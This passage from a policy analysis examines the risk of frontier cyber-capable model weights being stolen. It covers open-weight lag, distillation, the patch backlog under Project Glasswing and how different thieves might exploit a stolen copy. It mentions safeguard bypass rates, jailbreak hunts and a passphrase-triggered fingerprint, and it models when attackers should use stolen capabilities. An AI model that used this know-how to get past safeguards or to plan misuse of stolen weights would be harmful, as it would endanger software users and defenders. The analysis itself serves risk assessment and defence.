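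*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports the shortest lag, measured on a general index of AI ability. For each open-weight release, Raschka found when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The best open-weight model in early December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached about three months earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

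| Measurement | Abilities tested | Lag | Counted back from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short cyber tasks and simulated network attacks | 4–7 months | The open model's release |
| Lee and Barry | Several cyber tests combined | 6–7 months | Mid-October 2026 |
| Raschka | General ability | 64 days | The open model's release, 4 November |
| Raschka | General ability | 93 days | 3 December 2026 |

### Why the figures differ

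Part of the difference comes from the starting date. Lee and Barry compared GLM-5.3 with the closed models of six to seven months before October, but Z.ai had published its weights around the end of August. On the listed scores, the first closed models to beat it came out in April, so it was four to five months behind at its release, which is within AISI's range. This release-to-release figure is more relevant to theft because it estimates how long an attacker without a stolen copy would have had to wait. The October figure measures how far behind the best free model is on a particular day, and it grows until somebody publishes a better one.

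The lag also depends on which abilities are tested, and may be longer or shorter on cyber tasks than on general ability. Raschka put Kimi K3, an earlier model in the Kimi series, 95 days behind at release on general ability. On cyber tasks, however, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), placed it significantly below the newest leading models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to a closed model from six months earlier, but on cyber tasks it was similar to one from only four months earlier. An open-weight developer can catch up faster in a field it concentrates on. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise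 in controlled environments.

Results also depend on whether developers could have seen the test questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for testing AI models. Open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, so scores on public tests may make a model look like a better substitute for a withheld one than it is.

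Relying on one headline index can mislead too. In June, Dborin (2026, *Prediction*) extended the trend on a popular general index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He doubted this because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months for the whole period. On 3 December, Raschka's calculation, using a different index, put the lag at 93 days.

Estimates of how far open models lag in cyber ability are fairly close to one another. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research, using 291 tasks, put the lag at about 5.7 months. Four to seven months is a reasonable working range, although the real lag may be longer, given the results on private benchmarks.

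### What a benchmark lag leaves out

Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lag between two public releases leaves out that private period, when a thief could already steal the weights. GLM-5.3's weights came out a little under five months after the first outside defenders got Mythos Preview, and about six months after Anthropic began using an early version of it internally.

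A similar score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do the same job. Commey defines an adequate substitute relative to a specific capability, so a model might replace another for finding flaws but not for breaking into a network unaided. For example, eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, slightly above Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On a test of building working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

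Anthropic nevertheless thinks GLM-5.3 ended the head start. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published in late September, that models with abilities like Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in stressing the danger of Z.ai's models, but an Epoch AI experiment supports the claim for at least one important task. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 study Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

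These dates give a rough estimate of how much time defenders would have lost if Mythos Preview had been stolen. If someone had copied the weights on 7 May, a month after outside access began, defenders would have lost nearly four months on tasks that GLM-5.3 does equally well. If the theft had happened at the beginning of August, they would have lost about four weeks. On tasks where GLM-5.3 is clearly weaker, such as building difficult attacks, the loss would have continued until a better substitute appeared.

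By the time others match a withheld model, developers have usually built a better one, which a thief would rather steal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated network with stronger security than the earlier one and no planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model that only matched the April models would not be a substitute for Astra. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results are a fair guide to what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

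The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, in human working time. It estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, with the task length for closed models doubling every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open ones can. If the doubling time fell to three months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about 2.8. Stealing a closed model would then save the thief the same wait as before, but put them further ahead of everyone relying on open models.

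### Distillation as a shortcut

A company can catch up faster by distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers. Those answers contain the results of expensive training, so a company that collects enough of them can skip some of that work. But its model learns little about abilities that the company's questions didn't elicit.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on a large scale. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, according to Anthropic, and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary traffic. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges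 to MiniMax. It said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

A joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA on 8 September widened the accusation to six companies. These numbers and accusations show how much effort went into collecting answers, but not how much ability the imitators gained.

A White House memorandum of 23 April states that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) quotes the memorandum in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* and replies that this was true a few months earlier but is not always true now, giving the cybersecurity abilities of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as an example.

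Both could be partly right, because a company can distil a model and then improve the result with its own training. The finished model's score doesn't show how much came from each. GLM-5.3's developer built some of the model's ability directly, through practice on cyber tasks, and stopping distillation would not have prevented that. Estimates of the lag already include any help open-weight developers got from distillation, so a separate allowance for it would count it twice.

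A staged release can still slow distillation by limiting which answers imitators can collect. While only about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview, an imitator couldn't simply open thousands of customer accounts. The public version of a capability-gated model may also be a poor source of dangerous skills. An imitator who asked Fable 5 about cyberattacks, for example, would often get answers from the weaker model that handles risky requests. A theft removes both obstacles, because the thief can question the model without limits or filters and use its answers to train smaller models that are cheaper to run.

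### Whether the lag is long enough to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, argued that society should plan around this lag. The first developer to reach a capability pays a great deal for it, she wrote, but the cost then falls until many others can afford it, and trying to stop the spread altogether would require increasingly intrusive controls. She proposed using the time before a new capability becomes widely available as an "adaptation buffer", in which people build defences against misuse they know is coming. AISI similarly describes the lag between closed and open models as "preparation time".

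A lag of four to seven months leaves little time to repair software. Project Zero's 90+30 policy allows up to 120 days for one flaw. With a seven-month lag, flaws reported in about the first three months could go through the full process before a substitute appeared. With a five-month lag, only flaws reported in the first month could, and with a four-month lag, hardly any could.

Many repairs are finished before the deadline, but some take much longer. Commey assumes, for illustration, that defenders complete repairs at a constant rate, with an average repair time of 4.8 months. They would then finish 57% of repairs within four months and 77% within seven. If someone stole the model after one month, they would have finished only 19% by then.

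Open-weight models had not yet caught up with Mythos Preview in June, when Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had closed the gap with the leading ones. In July, both AISI and CAISI found that GLM-5.2, then probably the best open-weight model, was comparable on cyber tasks to a closed model from February. Defenders had about two more months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Z.ai added two weeks to that time by withholding the weights while selected security partners tested the model.

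Events in the autumn suggest that these months helped but were not enough. In late October, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described a flood of critical flaw disclosures that people had begun to call "Black October". Lambert read the reported strain on emergency response teams as a sign that the system was working, since more people were now finding and fixing flaws. The disclosures show that much repair work remained two months after a model close to Mythos Preview became free to download, though not how many of the flaws attackers had found first.

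How much defenders can do during the buffer also depends on whether they have access to the new model. Selected defenders can use it to look for flaws before attackers have anything similar. A hospital outside the programme knows roughly what is coming, but can only take general precautions, such as installing updates faster and keeping better backups. It can at least see when an open-weight release has ended the buffer. After an undetected theft, an attacker could already have the model while the hospital still thought it had months to prepare.

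## The record of Claude Mythos Preview: what defenders did with early access

The formulas for a head start depend on how fast defenders finish repairs, a figure Commey had to assume. The rollout of Claude Mythos Preview provides real figures, at least for open-source software. Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in such software, the reports it sends and the patches that follow.

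### From fifty organisations to open applications

Anthropic opened the model to selected defenders under Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, and a few unauthorised people were using it the same day. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for participants and a public report within 90 days, and it gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It also said that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Those partners therefore got access sooner than the official six weeks after Anthropic first used the model internally.

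| Date | Days since 7 April | Change in access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | 56 | About 150 more organisations join |
| 9 June | 63 | The public gets Fable 5 with safeguards, and Glasswing members get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | 66 | Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone |
| 1 July | 85 | Anthropic begins restoring both |
| 21 August | 136 | Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code |
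| 6 October | 182 | Security teams can apply for three tiers of access |
| 9 November | 216 | The public gets Fable 5.2 with safeguards, and vetted users can apply for Mythos 5.2 |

The June expansion covered 15 countries, according to CyberScoop. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Expands Mythos Access to 150 More Organizations* lists power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware among the added sectors, which had few members in the first group. The new organisations, about three-quarters of all participants, had the model for only the last 7 of the 63 days before the public release.

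Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the model's full hacking ability. Anthropic had invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past the safeguards. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. If the safeguards held, defenders kept their advantage for more than 63 days, perhaps until Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights almost five months after Glasswing began.

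Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to either new model. Anthropic then disabled both for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. On 30 June, the company announced that the department had lifted the controls and that access would start to return the next day (Willison, 2026). Defenders therefore lost Mythos 5 for almost three weeks, while a thief with a copy of its weights could have kept using it.

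Anthropic has since found ways to reach more defenders without giving them all direct access. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning tool that runs Mythos 5 on a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. The customer cannot ask the model for an attack. Security companies are building Mythos 5 into their own products in a similar way.

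Teams that need more access can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), the lowest tier covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and the middle tier adds authorised test attacks. The top tier has the fewest safeguards and now includes Glasswing's members. Anthropic tested the tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 simulated attack tasks. Its safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for the lowest tier and none for the middle tier. With middle-tier access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as without safeguards.

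Anthropic divides its latest models the same way, offering a safeguarded Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted teams. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on a test of simulated attacks and that its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, scored 61.7%. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends to the public for everyday work, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. The weights of Opus 5.5 would therefore be more useful for such attacks than those of Mythos 5.1, so a thief no longer has to steal a restricted model to get restricted abilities.

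### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

According to Anthropic, the AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks from beginning to end. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), put the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. Epoch AI was less sure how much the model had improved the finding of flaws in practice.

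That difference matters for staged release because Glasswing's members mostly wanted to find flaws, while an attacker also has to exploit them. If older models can find many of the same flaws, defenders without early access can do much of this work themselves, but a thief would gain the ability to exploit flaws, which is harder to get elsewhere.

Some evidence points to a large improvement in finding flaws. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. But Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the model may not account for the whole increase. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and he blamed uncritical press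 coverage for the idea. One of his readers replied that nobody could be so sure while Anthropic was withholding the data.

### From a finding to a patch

When one of Anthropic's models finds a possible flaw in open-source software, the company usually sends the finding to one of six security firms. The firm reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the people who maintain the program, often volunteers. The maintainers write and publish a patch, which users then have to install. Anthropic (2026) tracks most of these steps on a public dashboard.

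| Step | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | – | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | – | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | – | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Patch installed by users | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

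Most findings have not reached a maintainer. By November the firms had reviewed about one in six and confirmed 94% of those, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports that had gone through this review. Anthropic acknowledges that it has confirmed many flaws that it lacks the capacity to report. It had also sent maintainers 3,225 reports without an independent check, often because the maintainers had asked for everything, and those reports may contain mistakes.

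A second backlog forms once reports reach the maintainers. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of reported flaws rose by about 150 a week and the number of patched ones by about 23. By 2 November, maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. The May and November totals are not perfectly comparable, because the May figures cover only Mythos Preview and the November figures include other Claude models. Anthropic also removed many duplicate reports from the November count, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

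By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. The company gave an average repair time of two weeks, which seems hard to reconcile with so few patches. One likely explanation is that the average includes only finished repairs, which leaves out the slowest ones. Many of the reports were also recent.

Anthropic warns that its count of patches does not show how many users have installed them, and nobody has published that figure. Landolt and colleagues assumed that one-ninth of users install a patch each week. At that rate, even a patch released on 7 April would not have reached the last users until 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5. A patch released on 22 May would have reached fewer than a third of users by then.

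### Two counts of the same repairs

In September, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's disclosure ledger, which lists individual findings (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). The company's dashboard showed 421 at the time. Garrity suspected that Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger and had not checked it carefully enough.

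The gap between the ledger and the dashboard widened in the autumn. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found 217 fixed flaws in the ledger on 2 November, only 15 more than in September. The dashboard's count rose by 208 over the same period, though someone reading only the ledger would think repair had nearly stopped.

Timing probably explains part of the difference. Anthropic names the affected program in the ledger only after a waiting period, typically about 45 days from the patch, to give users time to install the patch. A recent patch can therefore appear in the dashboard's total before the ledger marks the flaw as fixed. The ledger also appears to be incomplete, because Garrity found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws, more than twice the number of fixes in the ledger. The dashboard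 is the better guide to how many patches exist, although outsiders cannot check most of its total.

Even on the dashboard's count, repair has been slow. If all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed 39% of that first batch after more than five months. With Commey's illustrative average of 4.8 months per repair, they would have fixed about two-thirds. Some of the early reports were mistakes that needed no patch, but many of the 629 patches must have been for later reports. Open-source repair was therefore probably slower than Commey assumed.

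### Why partners could move faster

Glasswing's partners found far more flaws than Anthropic's open-source scanning did. In the first weeks, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws in its systems, 400 of them serious. By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws found by partners between April and July, compared with 5,500 from its open-source scanning between April and October.

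These numbers count verified flaws, which may still have no patch. They come from a survey that only some partners answered. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, but it publishes neither a list that would let outsiders check this estimate nor the total number of these flaws that the partners fixed.

There is still good reason to expect partners to repair flaws faster. A company that finds a flaw in its own product can assign it to an engineer the same day, without having to contact a stranger, prove that the problem is real and wait for a volunteer to find time. Anthropic also saw this effect with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7. Businesses using it through Anthropic's scanning tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in about three weeks, which Anthropic attributed largely to their fixing their own code.

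Mozilla's 271 fixes also suggest that having staff and control over the code mattered more than whether the code was public. Firefox is open source, but Mozilla employs people to maintain it and decides when to publish a new version. It fixed almost three times as many flaws in one release as the maintainers of 281 other projects had fixed from Anthropic's reports by 22 May. Users still had to install the new version, which left the kind of delay that Epoch AI exploited in its GLM-5.3 experiment.

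Other large companies also published more patches. Anthropic reported that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Microsoft's monthly update fixed 55 flaws in February (Bicer, *Patch Tuesday February 2026*) and 570 in July (Bicer, *Patch Tuesday July 2026*). But February was unusually quiet, and Microsoft could have found many of the July flaws without Mythos.

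### Maintainers who asked for a slower pace

By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some had asked it to send fewer reports so that they could design patches. They were already handling large numbers of poor AI-written reports from other people. A model that finds bugs faster makes the shortage of time worse unless somebody also pays for the repairs.

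In October, Anthropic launched the Open Source Security Scanner, which lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the findings themselves. The company said it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The scanner shifts some of that checking from Anthropic to maintainers.

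Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. By early November he had assessed 34 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Six were real but of low severity, and VulnCheck lists the other nine as still awaiting a decision. Curl is only one project, and a well-tested one, but the share confirmed is far below the 94% that the outside firms confirmed. Those firms count a flaw as real even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer does not intend to fix it.

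Schneier's criticism came on 8 June, the day before the public release. He welcomed the discovery of so many flaws but thought there was "something fishy" about how few patches had followed, and he objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic had already explained on 22 May that most of the reports were still within the 90 days maintainers normally get, and that it was probably failing to count some patches because they came out without a public notice. It also accepted that it was adding work to an overloaded system.

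Anthropic has a reasonable case for keeping the details of unpatched flaws secret. It puts a digital fingerprint of each finding it plans to report in the ledger. When it later publishes the details, anyone can check them against the fingerprint, so the company can't change a finding unnoticed. The fingerprints don't let outsiders judge the thousands of findings that remain secret. Tech Brew relayed that Anthropic had relaxed its confidentiality rules so that partners could share what they learned with other companies and the public.

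### Sixty-three days, and a theft in the first weeks

There is no count of patches for 9 June, but if maintainers worked at a steady pace between May and September, they had fixed about 150 of the reported open-source flaws by that day. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, the figure was about 420. Even the 168-day window from the mathematical model would have ended on 22 September, with thousands of reports still open.

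Anyone who stole the model's weights early would have found almost all the serious flaws it had identified still unpatched. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its open-source findings as high or critical severity. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and agreed with the rating for 62%, so Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 to be real and serious. Maintainers had patched 75 serious flaws, about 2% of that estimate. Garrity showed that maintainers tend to rate flaws lower than the model does, but applying their ratings only reduces the estimate to about 3,500, so the patched share is still about 2%.

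A thief who copied the weights would not automatically have had Anthropic's list of flaws, but could have run the model on the same open-source programs and probably found many of the same flaws. The search would have taken computing power and time. The thief would also have had to turn each useful flaw into a working attack, the task at which Mythos Preview was furthest ahead of older models.

If the weights had been stolen on 7 May, 30 days into the programme, Mozilla and other companies with their own engineers could already have done a lot. For most open-source projects, 30 days was too short to get a report through review, let alone a patch to users. Even a theft in early September would have left attackers at most a few hundred fewer flaws to exploit in those projects. A head start cut short by theft would therefore have helped organisations that could fix their own software much more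 than those that depended on volunteers.

VulnCheck found that attackers have so far exploited 2 of the 442 published flaws it tracks, one in Ghost, a program for running websites, and the other in a file-sharing server. This is some evidence that most of the findings are not emergencies. It is weaker evidence of what someone who stole the model could do, because defenders already know about these flaws, and most attackers did not have a model like Mythos Preview when the flaws became public.

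### What would have happened anyway

Anthropic chose Glasswing's first members because their software was important. It did not set aside a similar group without access for comparison, so a before-and-after count cannot show how much of the repair was due to the head start. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before, but they were also searching harder, with free credits and a public deadline ahead. Some partners would have made progress without Mythos Preview, using Opus 4.7 or, from May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

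The ledger lists 18 published flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Either somebody else had found these flaws or a routine change had removed them. Garrity expects such cases to become more common the longer findings wait in the queue. They reduce the number of repairs that can be credited to Glasswing, and they are a small sign that other people can find the same flaws during the delay.

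Mosk's comparison with Chinese and Russian firms that had no access partly fills the gap. But those firms may differ from Glasswing's members in other ways, such as the customers they serve and how openly they announce flaws. His method also depends on public records, which will miss flaws that companies find and fix in their own systems without telling anyone.

The number of attacks that the head start prevented is even harder to establish. An absence of major attacks with Mythos Preview could mean that defenders fixed the right flaws in time, or that no capable attacker had the model. Nobody knows of a theft, so the rollout has not tested how defenders would cope with one. If someone did steal the model secretly, even the flaws that attackers exploited would be hard to interpret, because an attack doesn't normally reveal which model the attacker used.

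### Attempts to speed up repair

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber can speed up the early steps by letting more defenders search for flaws. OpenAI widened access on 7 May, 30 days after Glasswing began, which gave some organisations outside Anthropic's group an alternative. The two companies' models have remained close in performance. In the same kind of simulated attacks, GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's newer version for defenders, scored 61% and Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, although each company's models faced different tasks.

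Wider access helps most when the new users own the software they examine. A hospital supplier can fix its own product, but a researcher who scans other people's code adds another report to the maintainers' queue. AI-written patches still need human review because, as The Hacker News notes, they can introduce security problems of their own. Anthropic's newer grants address the shortage more directly. In August it announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source projects write patches and automate parts of the work.

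The US government's attempt is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws found with AI. It began work in mid-July under a June executive order, and participation is voluntary. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury runs it with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. Gold Eagle is meant to check incoming reports, remove duplicates, decide which flaws are most urgent and help get patches to the people who need them.

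Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse could be valuable if it filtered reports before they reached maintainers. Dan Lorenc of the software security firm Chainguard thought organisations had already become better at sorting real flaws from false ones. He thought it would be more useful to tell people about a flaw and what they could do about it, which might help with installation, a step that nobody measures. Alex Stamos, security chief at Corridor, thought the government should rebuild CISA's existing role instead of creating something new.

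Staffing may limit Gold Eagle just as it limited Anthropic. Reports enter through a system at Carnegie Mellon University, and Moussouris doubted that the analysts there had enough funding for a programme of this size. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months. Muncaster (2026), in *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, relayed a similar objection that better coordination doesn't provide the engineers to install fixes or the scheduled shutdowns they need to do it. Moussouris also wanted the government to record a baseline, because otherwise nobody would know whether the clearinghouse had helped.

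She also warned that collecting unpatched flaws in one place gives criminals and foreign governments a strong reason to break in and steal them. Anthropic's backlog of confirmed but unreported flaws is a similar target. Someone who copied such a list would know which flaws were real without needing a model's weights or the computers to run it.

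## Who is still held back once one attacker has the weights

If somebody copies the weights of a model like Mythos Preview a month into the defender-first window, one attacker has the model without its safeguards, and almost nobody else does. A developer that wants to continue with the remaining stages can give four reasons. The theft gives the model to one attacker rather than to the whole public. That attacker has good reason to hide the copy and use it sparingly. Running a large model takes many accelerators, the specialised chips that AI companies run their models on. The safeguards on the hosted version still restrain everyone who has no copy. If all this is right, the stages keep most of their value.

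How much a thief can do with a stolen model depends on who the thief is. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A stolen model provides much of the skill and knowledge, but the attacker still needs everything else.

### A state that keeps its copy secret

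After a state steals the weights, the remaining release stages no longer delay that state, but they still delay other states and criminals for as long as it keeps the copy to itself. The defenders selected for early access can also still repair flaws before the state exploits them.

Top states can spend billions of dollars and combine digital, physical and insider attacks, according to RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), so a state is the most likely thief of a well-guarded model. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that the most valuable model to steal is one that is not yet public, if it can speed up the thief's own AI research. He adds that a state has reason to hide the theft, because exposure would harm it diplomatically and lead the developer to tighten its security, so the state might not get a second chance.

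Hiding the copy discourages a state only from attacks that victims might see. The state can still run the model day and night on its own computers to look for flaws or train other models, and nobody outside would notice.

Whether a state would hold back even those attacks is a question of timing. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled someone who has a secret way into a rival's computers and must decide when to use it. Persistence, *P*, is the chance that an unused attack will still work in the next period. Stealth, *S*, is the chance that it will still work after the holder has used it. The stakes vary from period to period, and the holder attacks only when they reach a chosen threshold. If the stakes reach it with probability *p*, and the average gain is then *G*, the secret is worth

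*V* = *pG* / (1 − *wP* + *pw*(*P* − *S*)),

where *w* is what a gain of one unit in the next period is worth today. The best threshold is the one that makes *V* largest. Suppose the roll of a die sets the stakes, *w* is 0.9, and using the attack halves its chance of surviving. If an unused attack is certain to last, the holder should wait for a four or higher. If it has only a 10% chance of lasting, the holder should use it whatever the roll.

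The stolen weights stay usable, but an attack on a particular flaw stops working once the flaw is fixed. In 2014, unused attacks seemed likely to stay usable. Axelrod and Iliev cite research on hundreds of flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, which found that only 3–5% were independently rediscovered in three years. A defender-first window lowers persistence, the chance that an unused attack will still work later, because the selected defenders run the same model as the attacker on the same code and are likely to find many of the same flaws. A state that expects to lose an attack next month has a reason to use it now. It can still hold back attacks on software that nobody in the programme is checking.

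Past espionage gives some support to the idea of sparing use. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) discuss the SolarWinds campaign with Nevo, who led RAND's work on protecting weights. The hackers, whom experts link to Russian intelligence, used a software update to open a way into 18,000 organisations. They left most of these alone, installing malicious software in just over 200, and had about 14 months of undetected access. However, people controlled each attack manually, so a shortage of staff may have limited the campaign as much as caution did. A model that can carry out attacks by itself would ease that shortage.

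### A criminal group

Criminals have less reason than states to wait. Someone who makes money from stolen card details gains about as much this month as next, and Axelrod and Iliev find that when the stakes are constant, the best policy is to attack as soon and for as long as possible. Criminals who stole the weights would therefore probably do visible damage earlier than a state would.

Running costs are a bigger obstacle for criminals than for states. Commey notes that Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators for its open-weight model Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At an illustrative rental price of $3 an hour per accelerator, a stolen model of that size would cost about $4,600 a day to run. RAND's $1,000 budget for an amateur's operation would cover about five hours, and its $1 million budget for a major criminal group's operation would cover about seven months.

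A single attack can cost much less. AISI estimated that a long attempt on a simulated network, using 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. With open-weight models, the estimate was $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use advertised prices, which companies can offer because they keep their chips busy with many customers. A thief running one task at a time would pay more per attempt, but probably still little compared with the proceeds of a successful extortion. The need for accelerators therefore keeps out amateurs and slows small gangs, but a large criminal group can pay for them.

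Criminals are also more likely than a state to sell what they have. Banerjee thinks another state might pay more than $100 million for a leading model's weights, though he doubts they are worth that much when open-weight models are only a few months behind. He also expects that a thief who served the model to the public would lose money, because the developer has more chips and could offer its best model for less. That reasoning is weaker for a capability-gated rollout, because the developer does not sell the unrestricted version to the public and a thief who did would have no legitimate competitor.

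Resale can erase the difference between one thief having the weights and the public having them. If each holder sells one copy every three months on average, one holder becomes about seven after six months. Sellers have some reason to limit sales, since each extra copy lowers the price of the next. But every buyer could also use the model carelessly, resell it or publish it.

### A thief who publishes the file

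Banerjee can imagine activists publishing stolen weights because they believe models should be open. He thinks this is very unlikely unless AI makes hacking so much easier that groups with few skills can break into leading companies. He does not expect states to publish stolen weights, because doing so would damage their diplomatic relations.

Publishing the weights ends the delay for everyone who can run the model. Few people could run it at home, but that protection may not last, because anyone with enough accelerators can offer access over the internet to people who have none.

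The developer can show that a public copy is its own. Banerjee suggests training a model to react in a particular way to a secret passphrase, which the developer can try on a suspected copy. This works only on a copy the developer can query, so it can't reveal a thief who lets nobody else use the model.

Once stolen weights are published, the developer's release schedule may hold back law-abiding defenders more than anyone else. Criminals will run the stolen weights, but a hospital probably won't let its staff use them and still has to wait for the developer to give it access.

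### Casual misusers

Many people would misuse a powerful model if it were easy, but would not break into a company or rent a cluster of accelerators. If the thief keeps the copy private, these people can still use only the hosted version, with its safeguards.

Commey's baseline assumes that controlled access leaves 4% of the casual misuse that open weights with minimal restrictions would allow. It assumes that open weights with default safeguards leave 38%, because many casual users don't remove the safeguards even though a skilled user can. On those assumptions, moving from controlled access to safeguarded open weights makes casual misuse more than nine times as large, whether or not a state already has the weights. Commey chose the numbers for illustration, but it is hard to dispute that casual misuse would increase.

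Counting the people still held back can exaggerate how much protection remains. If 70% of the expected harm from early access would come from one state, and that state steals the model, the remaining stages can prevent at most 30% of the harm. If the state accounts for only 10%, they can prevent up to 90%. Nobody has measured these shares, and they probably differ between kinds of harm. Most of the harm from fraud and minor break-ins comes from many separate offenders, while a single capable group could carry out a well-planned attack on a power grid.

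### Defenders who wait or meet refusals

The opposite argument, based on the same facts, is that staging was supposed to put defenders ahead but now puts those outside the vetted group behind. The attacker with the most to gain has the unrestricted model, while most defenders either wait for access or use a version that refuses part of their work.

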